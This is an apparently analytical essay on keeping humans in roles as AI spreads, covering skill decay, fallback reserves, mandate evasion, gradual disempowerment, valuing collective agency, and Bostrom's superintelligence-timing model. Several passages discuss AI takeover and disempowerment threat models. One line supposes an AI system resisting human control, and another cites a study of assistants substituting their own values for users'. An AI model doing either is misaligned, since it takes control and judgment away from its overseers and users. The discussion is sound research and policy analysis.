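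Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They therefore place the critical threshold at about 0.85, although it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions.

They then required people to do some of their tasks without AI, with K at 0.9.

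| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Mandatory practice on 20% of tasks nearly doubles capability, to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving "the majority of human capability", but 0.305 is less than a third of the maximum. They do not relate capability to q, but if it were a rough stand-in for q, the mandate in the two-period example would be slightly worse than immediate delegation even with 40% practice.

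The model is only loosely tied to real data. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single result. One of these results was the fall in unaided detection in colonoscopy, which they attribute to lost skill although the study had no comparison group. They also fitted the learning equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a measure of delegation. The fit was close, but they acknowledge it cannot establish cause. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis" and say the evidence supports the rates of decay but not the sudden collapse.

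Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on professional benchmarks by human experts' scores, which puts GPT-4 at about the threshold in March 2023 and later models well beyond it. If they are right, people who delegate heavily should already be losing skill quickly, which should be testable. Whether the loss is nearly irreversible in the model also depends on how hard it is to relearn a skill from scratch. Raising the 0.01 in the equation to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from about 78 time units to 28, and Park and colleagues conclude that training programs, documentation and apprenticeships are worth protecting. That fits the accounting firm, which recovered in about two years with help from written rules and outside consultants.

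### Cheaper ways to keep a fallback

Gan and Gan study a similar problem in an organization that uses both staff and an automated checker to find errors. When the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organization has less reason to pay for staff practice. Their illustration compares organizations that differ only in how good their checker is.

| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
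|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed on average over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

These results also come from a model. The organization with the best checker misses fewer errors overall, so it has not made a mistake by its own standards. But it has stopped paying for routine practice, which leaves it very vulnerable at the start of an outage. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any outage would raise its costs by about 15%.

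An organization that plans to retrain people after a failure still needs a reserve of skill. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organization that must stay above a minimum level throughout has to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. Gan and Gan write that, instead of relying on human skill, the organization could use a second automated checker, delay decisions, suspend the service, bring in outside experts in time or tolerate more false alarms. In the illustration, allowing 20% false alarms instead of 5% during an outage would let the most exposed organization catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no additional skill.

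Some industries already require regular practice. To keep an active license, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and take an annual operating test. Operators who miss the shift requirement must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The reactor rule amounts to about a tenth of full-time work. If a tenth were also enough for the imaginary benefits agency, its officials could stay in practice by deciding about a tenth of the claims, and the agency would give up about a tenth of what it does when they decide every claim.

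Human-role mandates need someone to check that they are followed. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Putting a human in every decision costs more and may provide less practice, because approving a recommendation is not the same as reaching a decision unaided. Gan and Gan warn that requiring humans to click does not show that anyone is learning. Requiring a human in every decision makes more sense if a single mistake could be deadly and there would be no time to call in a reserve. It might also make sense as protection against gradual disempowerment, since a small reserve would not make the state depend on most of its citizens.

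Organizations can also decide role by role whether to automate. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring system developed at an AI lab of the bank Santander. If automation would save at least 15%, the system scores the role on four risks, including the loss of unwritten knowledge and the lack of a manual fallback. In their examples, automation would halve the cost of all four roles, but the system recommends automating only invoice entry. It keeps people in charge of incident triage because automating it would make the organization too fragile, and of senior software architecture reviews because they rely on unwritten knowledge. For coaching managers, it recommends that AI assist and a person decide.

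The scores come from invented role profiles and weights that the lab's own experts chose, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have no validation results yet. Their system also warns about processes that are at least 80% automated, but cancels the warning if regulation requires a human at any step. This assumes that requiring a human preserves real control, which a defender of mandates would need to prove, since that human might approve everything.

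### Evasion and competition

Even a well-designed mandate may fail if people can profit from avoiding it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may delegate authority to AI even when this violates the spirit, or even the letter, of the law. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to firms that don't, and perhaps to become uncompetitive.

The easiest way to evade a mandate may be legal. If a rule requires only that a person approve each of the benefits agency's million claims, and each approval takes 18 seconds, about three full-time employees could approve them all. The agency would save nearly all the money the mandate was supposed to cost, and q would be close to zero. As AI improves, the forgone benefit grows, and so does the temptation to comply in this way. A mandate that requires tested ability is harder to evade than one that requires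 a signature, but it is also more expensive to enforce.

Countries face similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. This worry probably applies less to psychotherapy, where a country loses little power by having human therapists, than to military planning, finance and scientific research. International agreement would help in those three fields, and Kulveit and colleagues think success depends on it.

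This is why Kulveit and colleagues see such limits mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones. That is a serious concession if a mandate is meant to protect human influence permanently, but it matters less if the mandate is meant to buy time, since the best policy in the two-period example was also temporary. A stopgap has option value, however, only if people can learn or build something useful before it fails. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the time to develop faster and more representative democratic processes and better ways to measure human influence, but they stress that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

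### Options that fail in the worst cases

Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are unsure about their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer toward it, and that this means preventing extinction and other existential catastrophes. If humanity survives, its descendants can still change course, which extinction would make impossible.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, agree that preventing extinction is worthwhile but think the option value argument for it is weak. They expect most of the future's harm to come from scenarios controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option well. Rozendal (2019) develops the point in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, in a section also available separately as *Extinction risk reduction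 has little option value*. The option is valuable only if future people are both able and motivated to change course, but a society with the power and wisdom to do so would probably not be in a terrible situation in the first place.

These writers were not discussing human-role mandates, and their objection only partly applies here. If a hospital's AI goes down, its managers are still in charge and want the service restored, so a fallback team remains useful. The objection is much stronger when the risk is gradual disempowerment, because those in power may not want to restore human roles and citizens may be unable to make them. The option to restore human roles would also be unusable if an AI system resisted human control.

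In the two-period example, suppose that three-quarters of bad outcomes are ordinary failures, each with a loss of 10, and that people can take over in 90% of them. The remaining quarter are losses of control, each with a loss of 90, and people can never take over. The average loss is still 30, and q is 67.5%, above the required 56%. Yet the mandate is worth only about 10.2, less than the 12 from immediate delegation, because people can take over only when the loss is relatively small. If q were the same for both kinds of failure, the mandate would be worth 12.9.

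A mandate can avoid the objection if it makes loss of control less likely. If the mandate in this example lowered that chance from 5% to 3%, and AI worked well in the remaining cases, it would be worth about 12.2 and would again beat delegation. A defender who is mainly worried about disempowerment should therefore argue that a mandate prevents it, not that people could reverse it afterward. A comment on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a forum post that collects versions of the objection, similarly limits the objection to preventing extinction for the sake of option value, rather than applying it to every attempt to keep options open.

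Lawmakers could also make the option to restore human control depend less on anyone's future motivation by having each delegation to AI expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. This would help against inertia and lobbying, provided people could still do the work when the delegation expired. It would not restrain a government that had stopped obeying its own laws.

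## Can cost-benefit analysis price the loss of collective agency?

Collective agency is a group's ability to decide together how to run its shared affairs and to put those decisions into effect. A society could lose it while becoming richer and healthier. Some philosophers' arguments imply that this loss would leave people worse off even if they gained by every other measure, and that no sum of money can properly represent it.

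Imagine two countries. In the first, people earn $50,000 a year on average and govern themselves through elections, courts and public debate, often badly. In the second, they earn $80,000, live five years longer and do as they like in their private lives, but AI systems make all the important public decisions and nobody can overrule or replace them. Suppose also that these systems will always treat people well. The claim is that the second country has still lost something. Assuming good treatment sets aside a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the state comes to treat its citizens as threats to manage. That harm would show up in people's incomes, health or daily freedom, so an analyst could count it like any other.

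*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts permanent disempowerment among the possible catastrophes from AI, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Disempowerment here means losing the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can therefore hand over many tasks without losing their agency, as long as they can still change those arrangements.

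Whether the loss is bad in itself is controversial. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People are dominated when someone holds illegitimate power over them, incapacitated when they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchised when humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. The people of the second country are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

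Bales mostly leaves open how bad each kind would be, but the paper's few remarks suggest that it depends on the case. A cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. If AI systems had moral status and already shared a society with people, it might even be just for them to have most of the influence because they outnumbered people, although that would not make it desirable to create such a society. In a forum discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter goes further and calls it "OK" for people to lose their economic power if they live well.

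### Values without a common scale

One argument is that self-government and income cannot be measured on a common scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

Suppose that someone has thought hard about the two countries and cannot say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it better than the other. Raising the average income in the second country from $80,000 to $81,000 would clearly improve it. If it is still no better than the first country, the two were not equal to begin with.

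A method that gives each option a single number cannot represent this judgment, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But the same person might be sure that the second country would be worse at an income of $51,000 and better at $500,000. Incommensurability in this sense leaves a range of cases with no clear answer, and allows firm judgments above and below that range.

Economists can reply that the person doesn't know how much income self-government is worth to them. The small-improvement test can't rule this out, since someone who was merely unsure of the amount would also remain undecided. Either way, a legislature would have a range instead of an exact price.

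The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1993 that people value different goods in different ways. They use tools, respect colleagues and love their children, and willingness to pay is an appropriate measure for only some of these attitudes. Most democracies treat political rights as a special case by banning the sale of votes, even when both buyer and seller would gain. But a country with such a ban can still decide that another polling station would cost too much.

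The legal scholar Cass Sunstein connects this idea to irreversibility. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he observes that every loss is trivially irreversible, because time runs in one direction. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean either the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, or the loss of something distinctive and irreplaceable, such as a species of tiger. Sunstein thinks the first conception best fits climate change and the second best fits the extinction of species. In *Irreversibility* (2010), he extends both to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics.

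Neither paper discusses collective agency, but both conceptions could apply to it. A country that lost its self-government would lose the means to correct later mistakes and a way of living together that higher incomes might not replace. The first conception can justify paying a premium to keep options open, but the second, according to Sunstein, does not favor any particular policy and only helps people see why they should not dismiss some losses as mere costs.

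Sunstein also insists that a good without substitutes need not be infinitely valuable. People will not spend everything they have to see their friends, and they take only some of the possible precautions to protect their children. American courts reason similarly. In a 1987 case about oil exploration in Alaska, the Supreme Court said that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, but it told judges to weigh that damage against other harms before halting a project. Both sides may also involve irreplaceable goods. If a mandate delays a medical treatment, some people will die waiting for it, and they are as irreplaceable as the institutions the mandate protects.

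### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff developed a second argument in the 1980s. He once asked a class about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of the students expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more said they would go to the resort. But nearly all thought it would be wrong to build it.

Sagoff concluded that people judge differently as consumers, thinking about what they want for themselves, than as citizens, thinking about what their community should do. Willingness to pay measures only the first kind of judgment. The second is an opinion about what is right, and people settle such opinions by argument, as a jury does. Finding out how much each juror would pay for an acquittal would not improve the verdict.

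Applied to AI, this would explain why someone might use a cheap AI system for legal advice and also vote for a law requiring human judges. An analyst who looked only at purchases would conclude that people did not care who ran the courts.

This difference can arise even if people have only one set of preferences. Suppose a million people can each save $100 a year by using an AI service, but if they all use it, each loses a say in public affairs that they value at $150. One person's choice barely affects this loss, so everyone uses the service and ends up $50 worse off. They would all vote for a limit, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend one if it included the $150. Similarly, an economist could say that Sagoff's students were willing to pay something for the valley's existence, and that the mistake would be to leave this out of the analysis.

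People also sacrifice little when they express an opinion as citizens. The students who opposed the resort were giving up a possible ski trip, and other people would have borne most of the cost of canceling it. This is a reason to tell voters what a mandate would cost them before asking whether they support it.

Sagoff's argument is stronger on how much each person's views should count. If people could buy influence over the decision, the rich would have the most, whereas each citizen has one vote. Analysts can adjust willingness-to-pay figures for differences in income, but they then have to decide how much weight each person should get, which is itself a political decision.

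### Life under a kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives a reason to object to the second country even if its rulers are perfectly benevolent. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whereas on a common view they are free as long as nobody actually interferes.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. The slave of an indulgent master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Citizens can be free under laws because they can challenge those laws and ultimately remove the government.

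Sparrow applies this to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Sparrow argues that even a friendly system, which many researchers hope to build, would leave people unfree, because it would still have the power to harm them and they could not stop it. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow writes, and concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a system.

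Expected value cannot capture this loss, because the expected harm is zero when the probability of interference is zero. Some of what Sparrow describes would still have effects that an analyst could count. People who depended on a superior's goodwill might fear that superior, try to please it, and find it harder to plan. But if the people of the second country felt no such anxiety, the only remaining loss would be one of status. Pettit considers that loss fundamental, but someone who thinks a harm must make a difference to people's lives could reasonably deny that it is a harm.

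In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument would also count against wanting God to exist. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would have more power over people than any AI, and people could not overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a state without domination.

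Luck's comparison is a good test of whether someone really objects to benevolent power. It offers less reassurance about AI, because God is good by definition, whereas engineers have to make an AI system good and could fail. Part of people's unease about a kind AI ruler may come from doubt that it would stay kind, which is a risk that cost-benefit analysis can handle.

Bales thinks that power over people can be domination even if they benefit from it, but that the harm must then be weighed against the benefits. Someone could accept all of Pettit's theory and still choose the second country if the first were poor enough.

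A country might vote to hand its affairs to AI. Sunstein points out that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, for example by adopting a constitution that stops them from acting on impulse. But constitutions usually allow amendments. If voters could never reverse the handover, they would lose their collective agency after that vote, and their grandchildren would be governed by AI without having chosen it.

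Pettit's theory supports some mandates much better than others. A benefits official whose decisions nobody can challenge also dominates the people who apply. Applicants might be freer under software whose decisions they could appeal to a court than under such an official. On this view, people need to be able to contest decisions and change who or what makes them. A rule that a human must make the first decision does not guarantee either.

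### Preferences that delegation itself changes

Cost-benefit analysis takes people's preferences as given. This is reasonable when a government is choosing where to build a bridge, but delegating public decisions to AI could gradually change how much people care about making them.

Suppose a mandate to keep humans in control costs each person $500 a year, and each would pay $800 a year to keep control of their public institutions. The mandate passes a cost-benefit test by $300. Now suppose the country delegates control to AI instead, and a generation later each person would pay only $200 a year to take it back. If restoring human control still costs $500, it fails the test by $300. Each analysis is correct for the preferences people have at the time, so delegation can pass a later test even though it would have failed the original one.

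Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to their circumstances "adaptive", as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Applying this idea to AI and self-government is a reconstruction, but research on chatbots describes a related problem in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment partly as making value judgments that are not authentically one's own. In its example, someone who wants to protect a forest but has little time asks an AI system to write a comment for a public consultation. If the system substitutes its own values for the user's, it risks disempowering that person, even if the substitution is well-intentioned. If many people used the same system, officials could receive thousands of comments and learn little about what the public wanted.

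The same study treats the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By that standard, people lose little agency when they forget how to calculate depreciation, but a good deal when they can no longer judge whether a public decision is fair.

But people also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who feared AI judges might find after ten years that they were fairer than human ones. A low willingness to pay to restore human judges would then reflect experience. Mandates influence preferences too, since people who have only dealt with human officials may distrust software simply because it is unfamiliar. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the preferences people had before delegation were the authentic ones.

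A later preference is better evidence if the people who hold it have experienced both arrangements and could still go back. Keeping human control in some regions would help, because people could compare the two and move between them. If nobody remembers self-government or could restore it, people's contentment is weak evidence about what they have lost.

### How economists value what nobody uses

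Economists can reply to all four arguments that choices about public money imply trade-offs whether or not anyone names a price. Suppose a legislature accepts a mandate that costs $30 million a year and rejects another that costs $300 million and would protect self-government equally well. It has behaved as if that protection were worth between $30 million and $300 million. If the legislature refuses to state a figure, voters will find it harder to notice if it pays ten times as much for the same protection elsewhere. Sunstein agrees that people cannot avoid assigning monetary values, at least implicitly.

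Cost-benefit analysis can also count the value people place on things they neither buy nor use. Someone who never plans to visit a wild area may pay to keep the possibility of going there. Economists call this option value, an older meaning of the term than the value of learning before making a choice. People may also pay so that their descendants can enjoy the place, which is bequest value, or simply because they want it to exist, which is existence value. Sunstein reports that American federal courts have required agencies to consider option and existence value when they assess damage to natural resources. Some economists doubt that option value is separate from the other values, so an analyst who adds all three risks counting the same benefit twice.

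Each of these has a counterpart for collective agency. People may want to be able to take part in politics even if they rarely do, to leave their grandchildren a country that governs itself, and to live in a world where such countries exist. An analyst who left these values out would be doing the analysis badly, but that would not show that cost-benefit analysis cannot include them.

No market reveals such values, so economists estimate them with surveys. A typical survey describes something at risk and a program that would protect it, then asks whether the respondent would vote for the program if it raised their taxes by a certain amount. The amount varies across respondents, and economists use the share who say yes at each amount to estimate what a typical household would pay.

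The best-known survey of this kind followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, estimated that the median American household would pay about $31 to prevent another such spill, even though most of these people would never see the coast. Multiplied by the number of households, this came to $2.8 billion.

Critics doubt that such answers measure a real willingness to pay. In a study that Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so people seemed to be expressing a general concern about birds. Respondents also don't have to pay the amount they state, and they usually demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it.

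In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be good enough to be a starting point for courts. The panel recommended asking people how they would vote on a program with a stated cost, which partly treats them as citizens.

All these problems would be worse in a survey about self-government. Respondents can look at a photograph of an oily beach, but nobody has lived in a country run by AI. Insensitivity to quantity would also be hard to detect, because it is unclear what a small part of self-government would be. If households would pay $200 a year to keep human judges and also $200 to keep all public decisions in human hands, their answers might express general support for human control and be very weak evidence of how much of it they wanted to pay for. Such a survey could still show whether support disappears at a cost of $50 or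 persists at $5,000.

### Experiments that price control

Laboratory experiments avoid one weakness of surveys because participants give up real money. Their results suggest that most people value making a decision themselves, apart from any better outcome it brings.

This is difficult to measure, since someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect to do better alone. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate that motive from valuing control for its own sake. In each of ten games, one player, the principal, started with the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal could delegate these decisions to another player, the agent, and had to state the lowest effort from the agent that would make delegation acceptable. At that level, the principal should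 be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

In one of the games, a successful project pays the principal 180 points if the principal keeps control. If the agent takes over and chooses the project that suits the agent better, success pays the principal only 140. Failure pays 100 in both cases. Suppose that the principal would choose an effort that costs 16 points and gives a 40% chance of success. Keeping control is then worth, on average,

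0.4 × (180 − 16) + 0.6 × (100 − 16) = 116 points.

Suppose also that the principal would delegate only to an agent whose effort gives at least a 60% chance of success. At exactly 60%, delegating is worth

0.6 × 140 + 0.4 × 100 = 124 points,

because the agent bears the cost of the effort. The principal treats 116 points with control as equal to 124 without it, so control itself seems to be worth 8 points, or about 7%. A principal who cared only about average winnings would have accepted an agent with a 40% chance of success.

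Averages don't reflect people's attitudes to risk, so the experiment had a second part. The researchers turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, one with the payoffs from keeping control and one with the payoffs from delegating at the lowest acceptable effort. Without saying where the lotteries came from, they asked the principal for the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each. If control had no value of its own, the two amounts should have been the same. On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, so they had given up something they considered more valuable in order to keep control.

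About 83% of the principals valued control positively on average, while 16% valued it negatively. Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of control. That value was higher when the two players' interests were more closely aligned, which is surprising if people want control mainly to protect themselves. Dislike of losses did not explain the results, nor did a belief that personal involvement brings luck, since 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. Mistakes are harder to rule out because a principal who set the threshold too high through confusion would also seem to value control, although the players had to answer test questions before they began.

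Two other experiments point the same way. In 2014 David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given their own beliefs about who would be right, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves about 56% of the time. They did so about 65% of the time, and on average were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control. In 2017 Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Tali Sharot found that people delegated too rarely, both when they could gain money and when they could lose it. Overconfidence did not explain this, and participants seemed to know that their choices were costing them money.

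Why people value control matters for any comparison with self-government. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the first experiment in France and Japan and in some sessions replaced the agent with a computer program that chose its effort at random. People still paid for control when no other person was involved. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the motive was self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. They found no sign that people paid to be independent of another person's decisions or to have power over someone else, although an earlier experiment with a different design found that independence mattered.

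This result suggests that people might also pay to keep decisions from an AI system, though a random number generator is a poor substitute for a system that decides better than they do. The result gives little support to the idea that people in these experiments were resisting domination. It also makes the experiments harder to apply to politics, because a voter in a country of millions almost never carries out a decision of their own.

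Only one of these studies examined joint decisions. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had some principals play in pairs who had to agree on every choice.

| | Value of control |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 17.0% |
| All 30 pairs | 17.6% |
| 21 pairs who decided smoothly | 8.6% |
| 9 pairs with conflict | 38.7% |

A pair counted as having a conflict if either member later reported feeling excluded or giving up at some point. Pairs without a conflict valued control about half as much as individuals did, and in four of the ten games the value they placed on it was not significantly different from zero. People who work well together may care mostly about the result. If this were also true of countries, the best-functioning democracies might be the most willing to delegate.

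Thirty pairs of players are too few to support that conclusion. Only nine pairs had conflicts, and the researchers sorted the pairs by what the players said afterward, so conflict may not have caused the higher value. Buffat and colleagues regard the value of control as a possible source of inefficiency, because a company wants good results and has no reason to care whether its managers enjoy deciding. But a democracy works partly for the people who take part in it, so satisfying their wish to decide could count as a benefit.

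All of these experiments involved small sums and private decisions. In the original study, control was worth about 27 points on average, or roughly 1.60 Swiss francs. Its value rose with the stakes, which is some evidence that it would matter outside the laboratory, but the researchers only doubled the payoffs, and that range is too narrow to show how much people would value control over the government of a country.

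If an analyst applied the 16.7% premium anyway, the value of human control in the two-period example would rise from 6 to 7 in each period, still well below the 10 from successful delegation. This calculation also gives the premium to everyone, although under a typical mandate an official decides. The experiments show that analysts should not assume that control is worth nothing in itself. They neither support nor rule out a large value for collective agency, since no participant stood to lose a share in governing anything.

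### Whose agency counts

Many people have little collective agency to lose. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. Influence can be very unequal in democracies too. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and reported in 2014 that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get their way even if they have little influence of their own.

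These facts weaken the claim that AI would take self-government away from humanity as a whole. People under a dictator might get better treatment from a fair AI administrator without losing any influence. But they could also lose the chance to gain influence later, especially if the dictator controlled the AI and no longer needed officials or soldiers. Their present influence is therefore a poor measure of what they could lose.

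Measuring value by willingness to pay can make existing inequality worse. Suppose ten town officials would each pay $100,000 to keep human control, because their power depends on it, and 990 other residents would each pay $100. The officials account for $1 million of the $1,099,000 total. That total mostly reflects how much ten people value their jobs, but the analysis would seem to show that residents in general place a high value on self-government.

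*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a way to measure power without money. It defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and proposes that AI systems increase this power and distribute it fairly across people and over time. Such a measure would not give more weight to the rich just because they can pay more. But the second country might score well on it because its people can pursue many private goals. The measure would detect what they have lost only if it included public goals, such as changing a law or replacing those in charge.

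A mandate can likewise keep humans in control without giving most people any more control. If the aim is collective agency, it matters whether the public can direct and replace the officials who keep their roles. Spending the same money on appeals, citizens' assemblies or better access to voting might do more for that aim.

### A range instead of a price

Even if collective agency has no exact price, a legislature can still compare it with other things. Suppose that after considering surveys, experiments and public argument, its members agree that a mandate would do a great deal to protect self-government, and that this protection is worth between $50 and $2,000 per person a year. They should accept the mandate if it costs $10 per person and reject it if it costs $5,000. If it costs $500, the analysis doesn't settle the question, and the members have to make a political judgment. They can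 give their reasons and let voters hold them to account.

The analyst's job would be to report how much money the mandate would cost and how many lives would be lost because of it, describe how it would affect people's control over their institutions, and say who would gain that control. Entering collective agency as zero because no one has measured it would be misleading, and so would treating it as infinite, because the lack of an exact price does not show that a thing is worth more than everything else. Someone who believes that agency should always come first needs a separate argument for that.

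## Do the same arguments count against mandates?

Critics can use the same arguments against mandates. If a rule keeps a better AI system out of a hospital and someone dies as a result, changing the rule later won't reverse that death. Anyone who gives extra weight to irreversible losses has to give it to these deaths too. Mandates can also be hard to repeal, because the professions they protect will lobby to keep them, so a society could get stuck without AI just as it could get stuck with it.

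Deaths from delay stop accumulating when the delay ends, while a permanent loss of human control would affect every later generation. But a permanent delay would also deprive every later generation of the benefits AI could have brought. Whether these arguments count against a mandate therefore depends largely on how long it would last and how much weight people who do not exist yet should get.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

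Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays can be a mistake. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient will die without an operation, but the operation might kill them immediately. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, though the patient could die in the meantime. About 62 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure diseases and reverse aging.

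The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

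which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

This reasoning takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because about eight billion people would die, not because it would prevent future lives.

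Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. In the basic model, the best wait in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk from launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all. The formula gives these waits:

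| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, most of the work is soon done.

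More elaborate versions change the length of the waits but not this pattern. Discounting future years of life usually makes the waits longer, and so does aversion to risk. The sick and the old have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do, because they are less likely to survive a delay. If doctors learned to slow aging without superintelligence, everyone could reasonably wait longer.

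Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to the case for quasi-option value, since the delay comes when people would learn most. In a version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

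### Who counts, and who consents

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician whose views on AI owe a good deal to Bostrom's earlier work, criticizes the paper's assumptions more than its arithmetic. Häggström objects that the paper ignores future generations and treats living people as if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. Most people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström doubts that many would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

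That is a guess about public opinion, but the model does lead to conclusions that few people would endorse. If launching had a 95% chance of killing everyone at once, and research could not lower that risk, the basic model would still recommend launching because it would give people 70 years on average instead of 40.

Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before building superintelligence. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to avoid responsibility. In his view, readers will take away a case for speed, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say that the paper only explored one point of view.

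Bostrom has replied to similar criticism online. He does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it could be one part of a more complex morality, so its implications are worth working out. His earlier papers did the same for the opposite view, which counts all possible future people. He also argues that governments already come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all future people equally. Concern for one's children favors a later launch, but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one.

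The first reply is a fair defense of the research, but the critics are right that the results depend mostly on the person-affecting assumption. The reply doesn't help anyone who wants to use the results to decide policy, because a small amount of concern for later generations changes the results greatly. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested generation would wait 8 months and launch at a risk of about 19%. If its members would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at about 6%.

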